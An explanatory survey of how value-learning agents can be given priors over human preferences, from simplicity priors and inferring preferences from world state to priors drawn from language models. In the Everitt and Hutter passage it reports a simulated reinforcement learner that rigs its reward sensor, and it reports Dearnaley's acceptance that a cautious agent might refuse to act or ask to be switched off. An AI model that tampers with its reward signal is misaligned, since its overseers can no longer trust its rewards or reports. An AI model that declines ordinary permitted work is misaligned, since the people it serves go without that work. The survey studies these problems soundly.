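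Judgements about rationality also vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing the case for another answer. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour without finding one.

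### Might the true explanation still be the simplest?

One objection to this conjecture is that the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics. You can explain the history of the universe by its laws and initial state, or by an empty initial state and a law that lists every event. The second explanation is absurd, but it is nearly as simple as the best way of generating the history. Even so, most people expect physicists to find the right laws by favoring simplicity.

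Another part of the objection is that an explanation can be complex without being more complex than necessary. Human behaviour is complicated, so the shortest program that generates it must be long, but that program may work by combining a person's real wants with their real way of planning. If so, the absurd pairs, which contain the policy, would contain this program plus a few extra instructions, and the true explanation would be the simplest. The proof about the absurd pairs doesn't rule this out. Past failures to find a simple theory of preferences are also weak evidence against it, since physics is unfinished too.

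Defenders of Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion answer that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including what would happen in other experiments. The equivalent task when studying a person is to learn the person's policy, and simplicity may well be enough for that. Separating the policy into wants and planning is a further step, and different separations predict the same behaviour in every situation. A person's head may not even contain a reward function.

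A reasonable explanation should also be more complex than the absurd pairs because it determines a person's biases, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best one. In the absurd pairs, this shortfall is the same for every choice, so describing it takes almost no information. A program that produces both the policy and a detailed account of its biases should be longer than one that produces only the policy, just as a compressed file of two different pictures is usually larger than a file of one.

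This would not be true if there were a simple way to calculate the biases from the policy. The critics say there would be one if the shortest program for human behaviour already contained the person's wants and planning as separate parts. So the disagreement is about how that program works, which nobody knows.

Even if the critics are right, their hypothesis gives a value learner limited protection, because it may make the true explanation only a few bits simpler than the reversed one. With a three-bit advantage, the true explanation of the neighbour's photographs is eight times as probable as its opposite, and clearing the building has a mean utility of about −31. The agent makes the right choice if these are the only two explanations. But if clearing has high utility under other candidate explanations, the reversed explanation has weakened the case against clearing, and more photographs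 won't restore it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan. People make such assumptions whenever they judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Schwarzer and colleagues also consider simplicity insufficient and instead train a model on behaviour in tasks where the rewards are known.

Weak assumptions about a person's behavior may not be enough to infer their utility function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that a person is learning to act well, so that their average regret shrinks over time. In general, the observer can infer only which action the person prefers in each situation, not how they rank the alternatives. For example, the observer might learn that the person prefers to keep a building without learning whether clearing it would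 be a nuisance or a disaster.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision could help reveal what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and matches the bet of a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and believe, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. In this situation, her two possible reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who could follow her reasoning could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob, but would first have to know which brain activity represents each.

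### Everitt and Hutter's utility prior

Everitt and Hutter avoid planners by having a person reward the agent directly. In their scheme, called value reinforcement learning, a candidate $u$ predicts a reward of $u(s)$ in state $s$, so the designers' prior $C(u)$ gives each possible reward $r$ the probability

$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u:\,u(s)=r} C(u)$$

The agent also has a distribution, $B(r \mid s)$, for the reward its sensor will report. The designers must ensure that $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ in every state where nobody has tampered with the sensor. The agent may take an action only if the two distributions agree in every state the action might lead to.

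Suppose a chess program doesn't know whether a position deserves a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and $C$ gives each a probability of one third. If the program rigs its sensor to report 1, $B$ gives that reward a probability of nearly 1. The two distributions disagree, so the program isn't allowed to rig the sensor.

The prior over utility functions therefore also determines which actions the agent may take. If $C$ doesn't match $B$ in ordinary states, the rule can also forbid harmless actions. With a finite set of candidates, designers can calculate a matching prior from $B$ by solving linear equations for a few states they know to be free of tampering. In a simulation with ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a sensor that reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule allowed the value learner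 to choose only states with an honest sensor.

The simulation used a prior that favoured simpler formulas. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether $B$ and $C$ could both be simplicity priors over all computable hypotheses and still agree. A further problem would arise if $u$ and $-u$ always had equal weight. The rewards $r$ and $-r$ would then be equally likely in every state, so a sensor that reversed every reward would pass the test. The simulation's prior wasn't symmetric, and the rule usually excluded such sensors.

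### From a prior to a value learner

In one online discussion of value learning, a participant said that a prior over utility functions is easy to describe in the abstract, because you can take the Solomonoff prior over programs. Another asked what these programs' inputs and outputs would be, and how the agent would update on evidence such as camera images and memories of its own actions.

The first question matters because a utility function might score either the agent's perceptions, as in de Blanc's second theorem, or states of the world. If it scores states of the world, the designers also need to represent those states in a form that every program can use.

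A simplicity prior can't answer the second question, because a utility function predicts nothing by itself. In Solomonoff's original setting, by contrast, each program predicts the next observation and so supplies its own likelihoods. Everitt and Hutter connect utility functions to observations by assuming that an honest reward equals the true utility, while Armstrong and Mindermann need a planner to make the connection. The building agent could compare the lengths of the programs for wanting a park and for wanting to preserve the building, but it couldn't infer from them how likely a person with either wish is to sit on the grass.

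## Priors drawn from human behaviour and the world people have made

A simplicity prior contains no information about people, but plenty exists before a value learner takes its first action, and designers can use it to set the prior. Other people have already stated or shown what they prefer, and the world is full of things that people have built, kept or left alone.

### Other people's preferences

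Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, modelled the preferences of pregnant women choosing a prenatal test for conditions such as Down's syndrome. The tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that risk against the information. Clinicians often used one utility function for everybody, so they recommended testing to every woman over 35. The researchers instead treated a new patient's utility function as a random draw from a distribution, which they estimated from the recorded preferences of 51 women.

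Their program starts with this distribution and finds the strategy with the highest mean utility. It then estimates how much the patient would lose, on average, by following this strategy instead of the one that is best for her. If the expected loss is above a set limit, the program asks her a question, updates the distribution and tries again. Each question offers a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program picks the question whose answer should improve the decision most.

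The model had 108 possible outcomes, but the program asked an average of two to four questions, depending on the woman's age. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, and the largest was 0.28. With a stricter limit, the program asked six to nine questions on average, and the largest loss fell to 0.087. The extra questions therefore helped most in the cases with the worst initial recommendations. It matters that the program asks questions before making a recommendation, because a miscarriage is irreversible.

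### Preferences that few people share

The shape of a population prior can cause it to give too little weight to a minority. Suppose that 90% of people gain 10 when an agent clears an old building and 10% lose 40. If the designers fit a single bell curve to these values, the curve has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15, and it gives a loss of 40 or more a probability of about 0.1% instead of 10%.

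Now suppose somebody tells the agent she would lose 40, and such answers have a typical error of 15. With the bell-curve prior, the agent averages her answer with the population mean and estimates her loss at 17.5. With a prior that has two separate groups, it becomes about 97% sure that she belongs to the minority and estimates her loss at 38. Both priors have the same mean, so they lead to the same first action if the agent expects to learn nothing. But the second prior lets the agent learn much faster from people with unusual preferences.

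Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, found that models with several groups fitted the women's preferences better than a model with one group. They also suggest using the population to smooth out errors in people's answers, and asking extra questions of anyone whose answers look atypical, in case she made a mistake. This is sensible when answers are noisy, but it means a person with rare preferences has to provide more evidence than others before the program accepts her answers.

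Small samples can also miss uncommon preferences. If 2% of people hold some preference, a random sample of 51 people has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Some people are also less likely to answer surveys. Suppose an agent manages 1,000 sites with different owners, 100 of whom want to keep their buildings. The other 900 all answer the designers' survey, but only 20 of these 100 do. The minority then makes up 20 of 920 responses, or 2.2%, so the agent starts with a prior of 97.8% on $U_1$, the utility function that favours clearing. This is just above 97.6%, the point at which waiting a year for perfect evidence stops being worthwhile, so the agent clears every site at once, for a total of 900 × 10 − 100 × 40 = 5,000. With the correct prior of 90%, it would have waited, cleared only the 900 sites whose owners wanted clearing, and achieved 8,100.

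An accurate survey would not protect every minority. If only 20 of the 1,000 owners wanted to keep their buildings, the agent's prior of 98% would be right, but it would still clear everything at once. Those 20 owners would lose their buildings because so few others shared their preference.

### Learning about the population from behaviour

Designers without a survey can let the agent estimate the population's preferences while it watches individuals. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a prior with two levels. Each person has their own reward function, drawn from a population distribution, and the agent is uncertain about that distribution too. Watching one person therefore changes what the agent expects of the next. In simulations, this model did better than one that assumed everybody had the same reward function, and its advantage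 grew as it saw more tasks.

A two-level prior can also give some probability to a preference that nobody has shown yet. Suppose the agent initially considers every possible share of pro-preservation towns equally likely, and then finds that none of the first 20 towns wants to preserve its old buildings. It gives the next town a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, of wanting to. That chance is enough to make the agent wait a year for perfect evidence, whereas an agent that copied the observed share would use a probability of zero.

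As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, an agent that learns from behaviour also needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume, as Bobu and colleagues do, that people choose better actions more often, and they estimate how strong this tendency is. In their alternative, a two-level model, designers state how far they expect people to fall short of the best possible behaviour.

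A prior that helps an agent learn quickly may still be a bad guide to its first action. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on about 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a cup and taking it to the bedroom. They looked for initial weights that would let the network learn a new task's reward function from a few demonstrations. These weights resemble a prior, though only approximately for a large network.

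| Method | Success on new tasks in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned starting point, no demonstrations | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Learned starting point, five demonstrations | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Average over earlier tasks, five demonstrations | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| No earlier tasks, five demonstrations | 65.4% | 76.5% |

The learned starting point gave the best results after five demonstrations, but an agent that acted on it before seeing any demonstrations failed about four times out of five in familiar houses. Training one reward function to suit all the earlier tasks on average gave worse results than ignoring those tasks. An agent can fail and try again in a simulated house, but one that could break something irreplaceable would need to wait for the demonstrations.

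### What an unbroken vase implies

The agent may be able to learn what people want from the state of their surroundings, without seeing them act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot in a room with a vase in the middle of the floor. The resident tells the robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still whole, so she probably took care not to break it.

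Suppose a resident who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in five, and one who cared would never break it. After ten crossings, the vase would certainly be intact if she cared, but would have only a 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, chance of being intact if she didn't. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about nine.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, generalises this calculation. Let $s_0$ be the state in which the robot finds the room, and $\theta$ the weights that the resident puts on features such as broken vases. The probability of the state is

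$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

where $\tau$ is a possible past, meaning a sequence of states and actions over the previous $T$ steps. The algorithm assumes that the resident usually chose good actions by her own standards, but sometimes made mistakes. It adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that lead to $s_0$, adjusts $\theta$ to make $s_0$ more probable, and repeats. The robot then adds the resulting reward function to the one it was told to maximise, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

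The researchers tested this in small grid worlds where the instructions left something out.

| Test | What the instructions omitted | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Don't break the vase | Walked around it |
| Toy train | Don't step on the moving train | Avoided the train and the vase |
| Apple trees | Everything | Picked apples, because the basket already held two |
| Batteries | Keep the train running | Put the last battery in the train |
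| Distant vase | Don't break a vase far from the resident's usual route | Broke it |

Penalising changes to the room saved both vases but gave the robot no reason to pick apples. The algorithm failed to protect the distant vase because the resident would never have gone near it. The vase would have survived whether she cared about it or not, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences. When the researchers let the robot consider other places where she might have started, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

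The inferred preferences were not always accurate. In the battery test, the robot inferred that the resident wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain why a battery was missing. The algorithm also keeps only its best estimate of $\theta$. A version that kept a full distribution, which value learning requires, was noisier and slower.

The robot's inferences depend on how long it thinks people have been acting. It learns little from the state if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it can still learn what to leave alone, because a vase that has survived longer is better evidence that people took care not to break it. But it becomes worse at learning what to do, since someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

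This evidence is especially useful to the agent with the old building because it is available on the first morning, before any visitors arrive. Suppose that the building has stood for 50 years, and that if people wanted the site cleared, there was a 5% chance each year that somebody would clear it. The building would then have had only about an 8% chance of surviving this long, whereas it was certain to survive if people wanted to keep it. Its survival therefore lowers a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$ to about 0.41, well below the 0.80 at which clearing becomes worthwhile. But if nobody could have cleared the site until the agent brought its machinery, the building would be standing either way and the prior would stay at 0.90, so an agent learns less from what people left alone when it can do more things that they couldn't.

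*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the initial state as a choice people made from all the states they could have left behind. On this view, an untrodden carpet suggests that people don't want anyone to walk on it, but the inference can go wrong when people did not choose the state. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

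### Simulating the past backwards

The original algorithm has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in a tiny world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead trains neural networks to guess, one step at a time, what came before the present state. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the guessed past, using its current estimate of what the person wants. If it estimates that she wants to break the vase, the forward simulation ends with a broken vase. But the vase is whole in the present state, where every backward simulation started, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of the reward for broken vases.

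Lindner and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated bodies that run, hop or balance. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance in much the same way, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. Simpler methods that rewarded similarity to the snapshot did not learn this. But with ten snapshots each, one of them was better than the full algorithm at running backwards. It scored 96% as much as a policy trained on the true reward, while the full algorithm scored 59%.

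These tests fall short of showing that a robot could infer what people want in a real house. The backward simulations covered at most ten steps, because errors accumulated over longer periods, and the networks were hard to train. The method also assumes that one person produced the present state, whereas the state of a shared house reflects what several people wanted and how they interfered with each other. Even one person's room can mislead, since, as Lindner and colleagues point out, a messy room may belong to someone who likes tidiness but has been too busy to clean.

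### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

Roger Dearnaley made a broader argument in an online exchange with Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the vase research. He argued that a value learner's surroundings are extraordinarily good for people compared with a random arrangement of matter, because people have spent a long time improving them and natural selection had already adapted people to life on this planet. A large or random change is therefore very likely to make things worse.

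Dearnaley would have the prior give any state far from what the agent has observed a low expected utility and great uncertainty, nearly all of it on the downside. For a powerful agent, the distribution should extend down to human extinction. Asking people would not be enough to remove this pessimism, since they may be wrong about situations they have never experienced. Before moving people to Mars, for example, an agent should investigate whether they would be happy there, not just ask them whether it sounds fun.

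This prior accounts for the oxygen that the vase algorithm misses, because it applies regardless of who or what made the present state good. It can also stop the agent from acting even when a disaster is improbable, as a catch-all candidate with a very low utility can.

Dearnaley accepted that such an agent might do nothing, or might announce on startup that it was too dangerous to exist and ask people to switch it off. He thought designers should respond with more data about which states are safe rather than a less cautious prior.

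The prior also requires a measure of how unfamiliar a state is. Cities often demolish old buildings, so an agent has little reason for pessimism if it classifies the result of clearing the site as "a city with one building fewer", but the result is unprecedented if the agent classifies it as "a world without this building". Dearnaley's argument that people would already have reached a good state if they could is also weakest for states that only a powerful agent can reach. Those states include the worst disasters, but also most of the benefits people might want from such an agent.

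Shah liked the idea and said it had motivated his own work on learning from the state of the world. His main objection was that the idea describes how an agent should reason, while the harder problem is building one that reasons that way. This is especially hard with neural networks, because designers train them instead of writing their beliefs in directly. Dearnaley agreed that his proposal addressed only what the agent should aim for. The vase research illustrates the difficulty of building such an agent, since even its simple inference took considerable work to extend beyond a grid.

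### Inferring values from other values

A prior can distinguish better between unfamiliar states if the agent understands why people want what they want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that people can confidently predict that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if he has never encountered one. They know that he values his health and that a scorpion would threaten it. Population statistics can predict well which songs somebody will like, but not how people would value an outcome that has never happened.

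De Font-Reaulx proposes that agents use models of how people reason to infer some of a person's values from others. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, for example, the agent should infer that she wants to avoid flu. An agent that looks only at her behaviour might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and offer her another injection when she is already immune.

The value of an outcome $o$ is then its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus its effects on other outcomes $x_i$ that the person cares about:

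$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \left[V(x_i) - V(\neg x_i)\right]\left[P(x_i \mid o) - P(x_i \mid \neg o)\right]$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own estimates of what $o$ would cause. Suppose Miriam rates having flu as 100 units worse than not having it, and believes vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Vaccination is then worth 6 units to her, but it would be worth nothing if she thought she was already immune.

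The agent with the old building could use the same method before anyone had expressed an opinion about demolition. If the neighbours value meeting each other at 50, and they think clearing the building would cut the chance that they keep meeting from 90% to 20%, the expected loss to them from clearing it is 35. The agent could also infer that they would welcome some unfamiliar changes, such as a new meeting hall, though Dearnaley's prior would count against such changes. It could likewise infer that people would object to a catastrophe that nobody has experienced, because they would lose so much that they care about.

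But the formula can't supply $r(o)$. If the neighbours also love the building for its own sake, and the agent sets $r(o)$ to zero because it has no evidence of this, it will underestimate the loss. De Font-Reaulx's proposal is theoretical, and he leaves open what to do when a value rests on a false belief. If somebody smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, the agent has to decide whether to help him get cigarettes. The neighbours may be wrong too, if they believe they will keep meeting after the building is gone.

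## Using pretrained language models as priors

People have written a great deal about what they want, and a pretrained language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has learned much of it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it can't do this well without some information about people's preferences. If a story says that a woman ran back into a burning house to save her family's, "photographs" is a more likely next word than "bills". The model can learn this even if nobody wrote that people want to keep family photographs.

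Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *LAMPP* that large text collections describe almost every part of human life and are much easier to obtain than robot demonstrations. Text also covers preferences that are hard to infer from people's surroundings, such as the need for oxygen that the vase algorithm missed. But a language model predicts what people write, which can differ from what they want, so designers need to check its probabilities against real preferences.

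Designers can get a prior over what people want from a language model in three ways. They can write the hypotheses themselves and use the model's probability for each, have the model generate the hypotheses, or have it choose features and weights for a separate Bayesian model.

### Reading off probabilities

LAMPP is the earliest of the methods described here. In one test, a robot searched an unfamiliar simulated house for an object such as a television. It had a map of the rooms, but the map didn't show where the objects were. The method has four steps:

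1. For each type of room, the program gives the language model GPT-3 a statement such as "a bedroom has a television" and compares the probabilities of "plausible" and "implausible" as the next word.
2. It divides the probability of "plausible" by the sum of the two. The result is the prior probability that the object is in that room.
3. The robot goes to the room with the highest prior among those it hasn't visited.
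4. When its camera may have found the object, the robot combines the prior with the camera system's confidence. It stops searching if the resulting probability is above a threshold.

The robot found its target in 66.5% of cases, averaged over types of object, compared with 52.1% when it used a uniform prior over rooms. The success rate for televisions was 33 points higher than that of the original navigation system, which had no language model. There was no gain for plants, which people keep in any room. The robot succeeded in 61.2% of cases when it followed the language model's order of rooms but ignored the probabilities.

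In another test, LAMPP identified the steps of tasks in instructional videos. The language model helped only slightly, raising the share of steps identified from 44.4% to 45.7%. GPT-3 tended to put the steps in the order the prompt listed them.

These priors were about objects and the order of actions, but designers can use the same technique for statements about preferences.

### Photographs and takeaway menus

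Suppose a household robot, told only to clear out a study, finds a box of family photographs and a pile of takeaway menus. Discarding either is worth 10 if the owner doesn't want it and −40 if she does, and keeping it is worth 0. A uniform prior gives each a 50% chance of being wanted.

Suppose the designers give a language model the statement "the owner wants to keep the family photographs". The model assigns a probability of 0.57 to "plausible" and 0.03 to "implausible", so the prior is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.03), or 95%. The same procedure produces a prior of 10% for the menus.

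| Item and prior | Chance the owner wants it | Mean utility of discarding it | The same, if the loss is 8 instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, uniform | 50% | −15 | 1 |
| Menus, uniform | 50% | −15 | 1 |
| Photographs, language model | 95% | −37.5 | −7.1 |
| Menus, language model | 10% | 5 | 8.2 |

With the uniform prior, the robot keeps everything if the loss is 40 and throws everything away if it is 8, because the prior does not distinguish the photographs from the menus. With the language-model prior, it keeps the photographs and throws away the menus in both cases, before it has seen the owner do anything.

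The result can depend on how the designers phrase the question. Suppose they also score the opposite statement, that the owner wants to throw the menus away, and get only 0.30. The two scores should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.40. Rescaling them raises the chance that she wants the menus to 25%, so with a loss of 40 the robot now keeps them. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores across objects when labelling images, but not when searching for an object. In this example, only the probabilities come from the language model, and the designers still choose the utilities.

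A language model can also help with updating by helping to supply the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the designers list the possible goals and a language model predicts how a person would act under each one. The system compares these predictions with what the person has done, then passes its probabilities over the goals to the robot's planner.

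### Letting the model propose the goals

A language model can also suggest hypotheses that designers would have left out. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses one to generate a small pool of hypotheses, each with an English description and a program that tests it against the evidence. Hypotheses with shorter descriptions get a higher prior, so this is a kind of simplicity prior with English as the description language.

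*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to assistance games. In an "open-universe assistance game", the person has a set of goals that can change during the conversation, instead of one fixed goal from a predefined set. The agent's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies. For example, a shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then add that it must contain no dairy.

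Exact Bayesian updating is infeasible when a goal can be any sentence. Ma and colleagues therefore propose an approximate method called GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue". After each round of conversation, a language model suggests new sets of goals, including ones the person has only implied, and removes those that no longer fit. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two points added to its win score, $\alpha$, and the loser two points added to its loss score, $\beta$. A tie counts as a win for both if they are equally likely and as a loss for both if they are equally unlikely. GOOD treats each set's true win rate as uncertain, with a Beta distribution whose mean is

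$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

If this mean is high enough and the variance low enough, GOOD passes the set to another language-model query, which chooses the next action. It also passes on the other sets, labeled as less likely, so the agent can ask about them.

A set that wins four comparisons and loses one has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of about 0.015. After 20 wins and five losses, the mean is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.003. The language model makes every comparison, so the variance can fall without the person saying anything new. A low variance therefore reflects consistent judgements by the model, which are weaker evidence than repeated statements from the person.

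Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of 20 candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison ranked one of them first every time, while asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a language model generated the candidates, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, and the other methods did about as well. Ranking can't select a right answer that isn't on the list, though GOOD has further chances to add it during a conversation.

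In simulated grocery shopping, household tasks and programming, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that didn't track goals explicitly, while costing only slightly more per round. Language models scored most of these tests. In a small check, their scores for actions and shopping carts correlated with people's at 0.99 for part of the shopping test and 0.85 for part of the household test.

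### Using the list of goals well

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a method for a robot that takes turns with a person on tasks such as preparing a meal. The person states a preference, such as "a sweet, healthy breakfast", and starts fetching ingredients. A language model summarises what the person has said and done, then suggests plausible dishes with a score for each. It updates this list after every action.

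To choose its next step, the robot considers sequences of future actions by both partners. A language model scores how strongly each plausible goal $g$ and stated preference $l$ favours an action $a$. BALI calls these scores attractor fields, $F_g(a)$ and $F_l(a)$, and adds them up with adjustable weights:

$$S(a) = \sum_g w_g F_g(a) + \sum_l w_l F_l(a)$$

The robot picks the sequence with the highest total, carries out its first action and plans again after the person's next move.

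BALI also decides when to ask a question. It measures its uncertainty about the goal by the entropy $H = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$, which is zero if one goal is certain and $\log n$ if $n$ goals are equally likely. The robot asks a question when $H$ exceeds $C \log n$, where $C$ is a penalty for interrupting that is highest just after a question and then falls. If four dishes have probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 68% of its maximum, so the robot asks once $C$ drops below 0.68. It picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. For example, "Warm or chilled?" would distinguish oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

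Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 recipes, which took about 23 steps on average. The robot knew which recipes were possible in the closed version, where it had the full list, but not in the open version. Every unnecessary step counted as a mistake.

| Method | Mistakes, open | Best guess right, open | True recipe in top three, open | Mistakes, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
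| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% | 87.3% | 6.20 |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% | 4.98 |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% | 1.92 |
| BALI with questions | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% | 1.64 |

In the open version, the first three methods guessed the recipe correctly about equally often, but BALI made little more than a third as many mistakes as the other two. Better guesses can't explain such a large gap. GOOD, as Ghose and colleagues implemented it, chose an action to suit its most probable goal, whereas BALI considered all the plausible goals and looked ahead. For example, if the person might want pasta with red or white sauce, BALI can boil water, which is useful for both. Asking questions made BALI's best guess right much more often, but prevented less than one additional mistake per session.

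A good list also matters. With the full list of recipes, GOOD made 4.98 mistakes, about as many as BALI made without questions when it had to generate its own list. Completing the list helped GOOD about as much as switching to BALI did in this test. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because BALI also used the person's actions, which GOOD ignored, and more often had the true recipe among its top three guesses.

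BALI's scoring resembles maximising mean utility, except that attractor fields can't be negative. A goal can therefore favour an action or be neutral, but it can't count against the action, which matters when the action is irreversible. Pouring chocolate into a savoury stew gets the same score under the stew goal as an irrelevant step. The rule for asking questions also doesn't depend on the stakes. If the robot in the study is 95% sure that the owner wants the photographs, its entropy is 29% of the maximum. It will ask her only if the penalty for interrupting is below 0.29, whether a mistake would lose 4 units of utility or 4,000.

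Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot arm with three people and mock ingredients. One person asked for "something quick" and started making a smoothie. The robot correctly inferred that the dish contained fruit, but it began blending before it had fetched everything, which would have been a small irreversible mistake with real fruit.

### Choosing features and weights

A language model can supply only the features and the prior, while a separate Bayesian model does the calculations. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024) introduced one such system, OPEN, and tested it on news recommendations. GPT-4 lists ten features that readers might care about, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Each feature's weight gets a bell-curve prior centred on zero, with a wider spread for higher-ranked features.

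The Bayesian model then finds the most informative choice between two kinds of article, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with example headlines. After the reader answers, the Bayesian model updates the weights and picks another question. Finally, GPT-4 scores real articles on the ten features, and the Bayesian model predicts which ones the reader will prefer.

About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. Given the same questions and answers, OPEN predicted their choices better than a language model did. OPEN also learned more from its own questions than from questions a language model chose without Bayesian calculations. One person complained that a chatbot without these calculations behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

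OPEN's prior reflects which features matter but not whether people like or dislike them. Before the first answer, every article has a mean utility of zero, so the prior helps the agent choose a first question but not a first recommendation. An agent that had to act without asking would also need a prior that reflects which features people like and which they dislike.

In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) obtain the direction and size of each weight by asking a language model about trade-offs. For a choice between a train, a car and a proposed high-speed line in Switzerland, they describe a traveller's age, income and reason for travelling. They then ask how many francs this person would pay to save an hour, and how much extra the person would pay to go by train or car if time and price were equal. If the answer for time is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc, so a route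 that takes 40 minutes longer has to be 20 francs cheaper to compete. These answers become the centre of a bell-curve prior, which the agent updates as the traveller makes choices.

Expressing everything in money puts one person's preferences in common units, so the language model doesn't have to assign utilities on an arbitrary scale. This doesn't settle how to compare rival moral theories, or what to do when people refuse to put a price on something. Arcanjo and colleagues had to ask for desirability ratings between −100 and 100, rather than amounts of money, for one set of credit-card offers with disguised terms.

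They tested the method on seven sets of choices, with 100 people from each. Before seeing any of a person's choices, the method predicted them better than a prior centred on zero on all seven sets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. In the Swiss survey, accuracy was 62.5% with the method and 25.8% with the zero-centred prior, which was below the 35% expected from random guessing. Averaging over weights of both signs favoured options with extreme values, such as a very long or a very short journey. A prior that contains no information about people can therefore push an agent towards extreme choices.

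A single observed choice eliminated the language model's advantage in accuracy on three of the seven datasets. The model therefore helped most with decisions made before the agent had any evidence, when an irreversible mistake is hardest to prevent. Even so, a small survey would usually have been better. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, the prior was as useful as data from about 6 to 40 surveyed people. Most of its value came from general knowledge of the task, and details about the individual usually added little.

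In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) combine a language model with what a robot has learned from demonstrations. If the demonstrations clearly show how people feel about a feature, the robot keeps what it learned. If people neglected a relevant feature while teaching, the prior on its weight is flat, so the robot asks mostly about that feature. If the language model classifies a feature as irrelevant, such as an apple on the table when the task is to carry coffee, the prior holds its weight close to zero. In simulation, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. But if the model wrongly classified the photographs as irrelevant to clearing a study, the prior would give the robot little reason to keep them or ask about them.

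### Combining words with corrections

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use language models to interpret what people say while correcting a robot. Suppose a driver turns the wheel of a semi-autonomous car near some traffic cones and says, "Stay away from the cones!" The movement also changes the car's position in its lane, so on its own it could mean several things. One language-model query identifies which features the driver is talking about. Another estimates how much the weight on each feature should change and how precisely the words specify this. For each feature $i$, the new weight is

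$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i \sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change in the feature caused by the physical correction, and $\mu_i$ is the change in weight inferred from the words. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is low if the words are specific. $\Lambda_i$ measures how strongly the prior keeps the weight near its old value, and is high if the driver wasn't talking about that feature.

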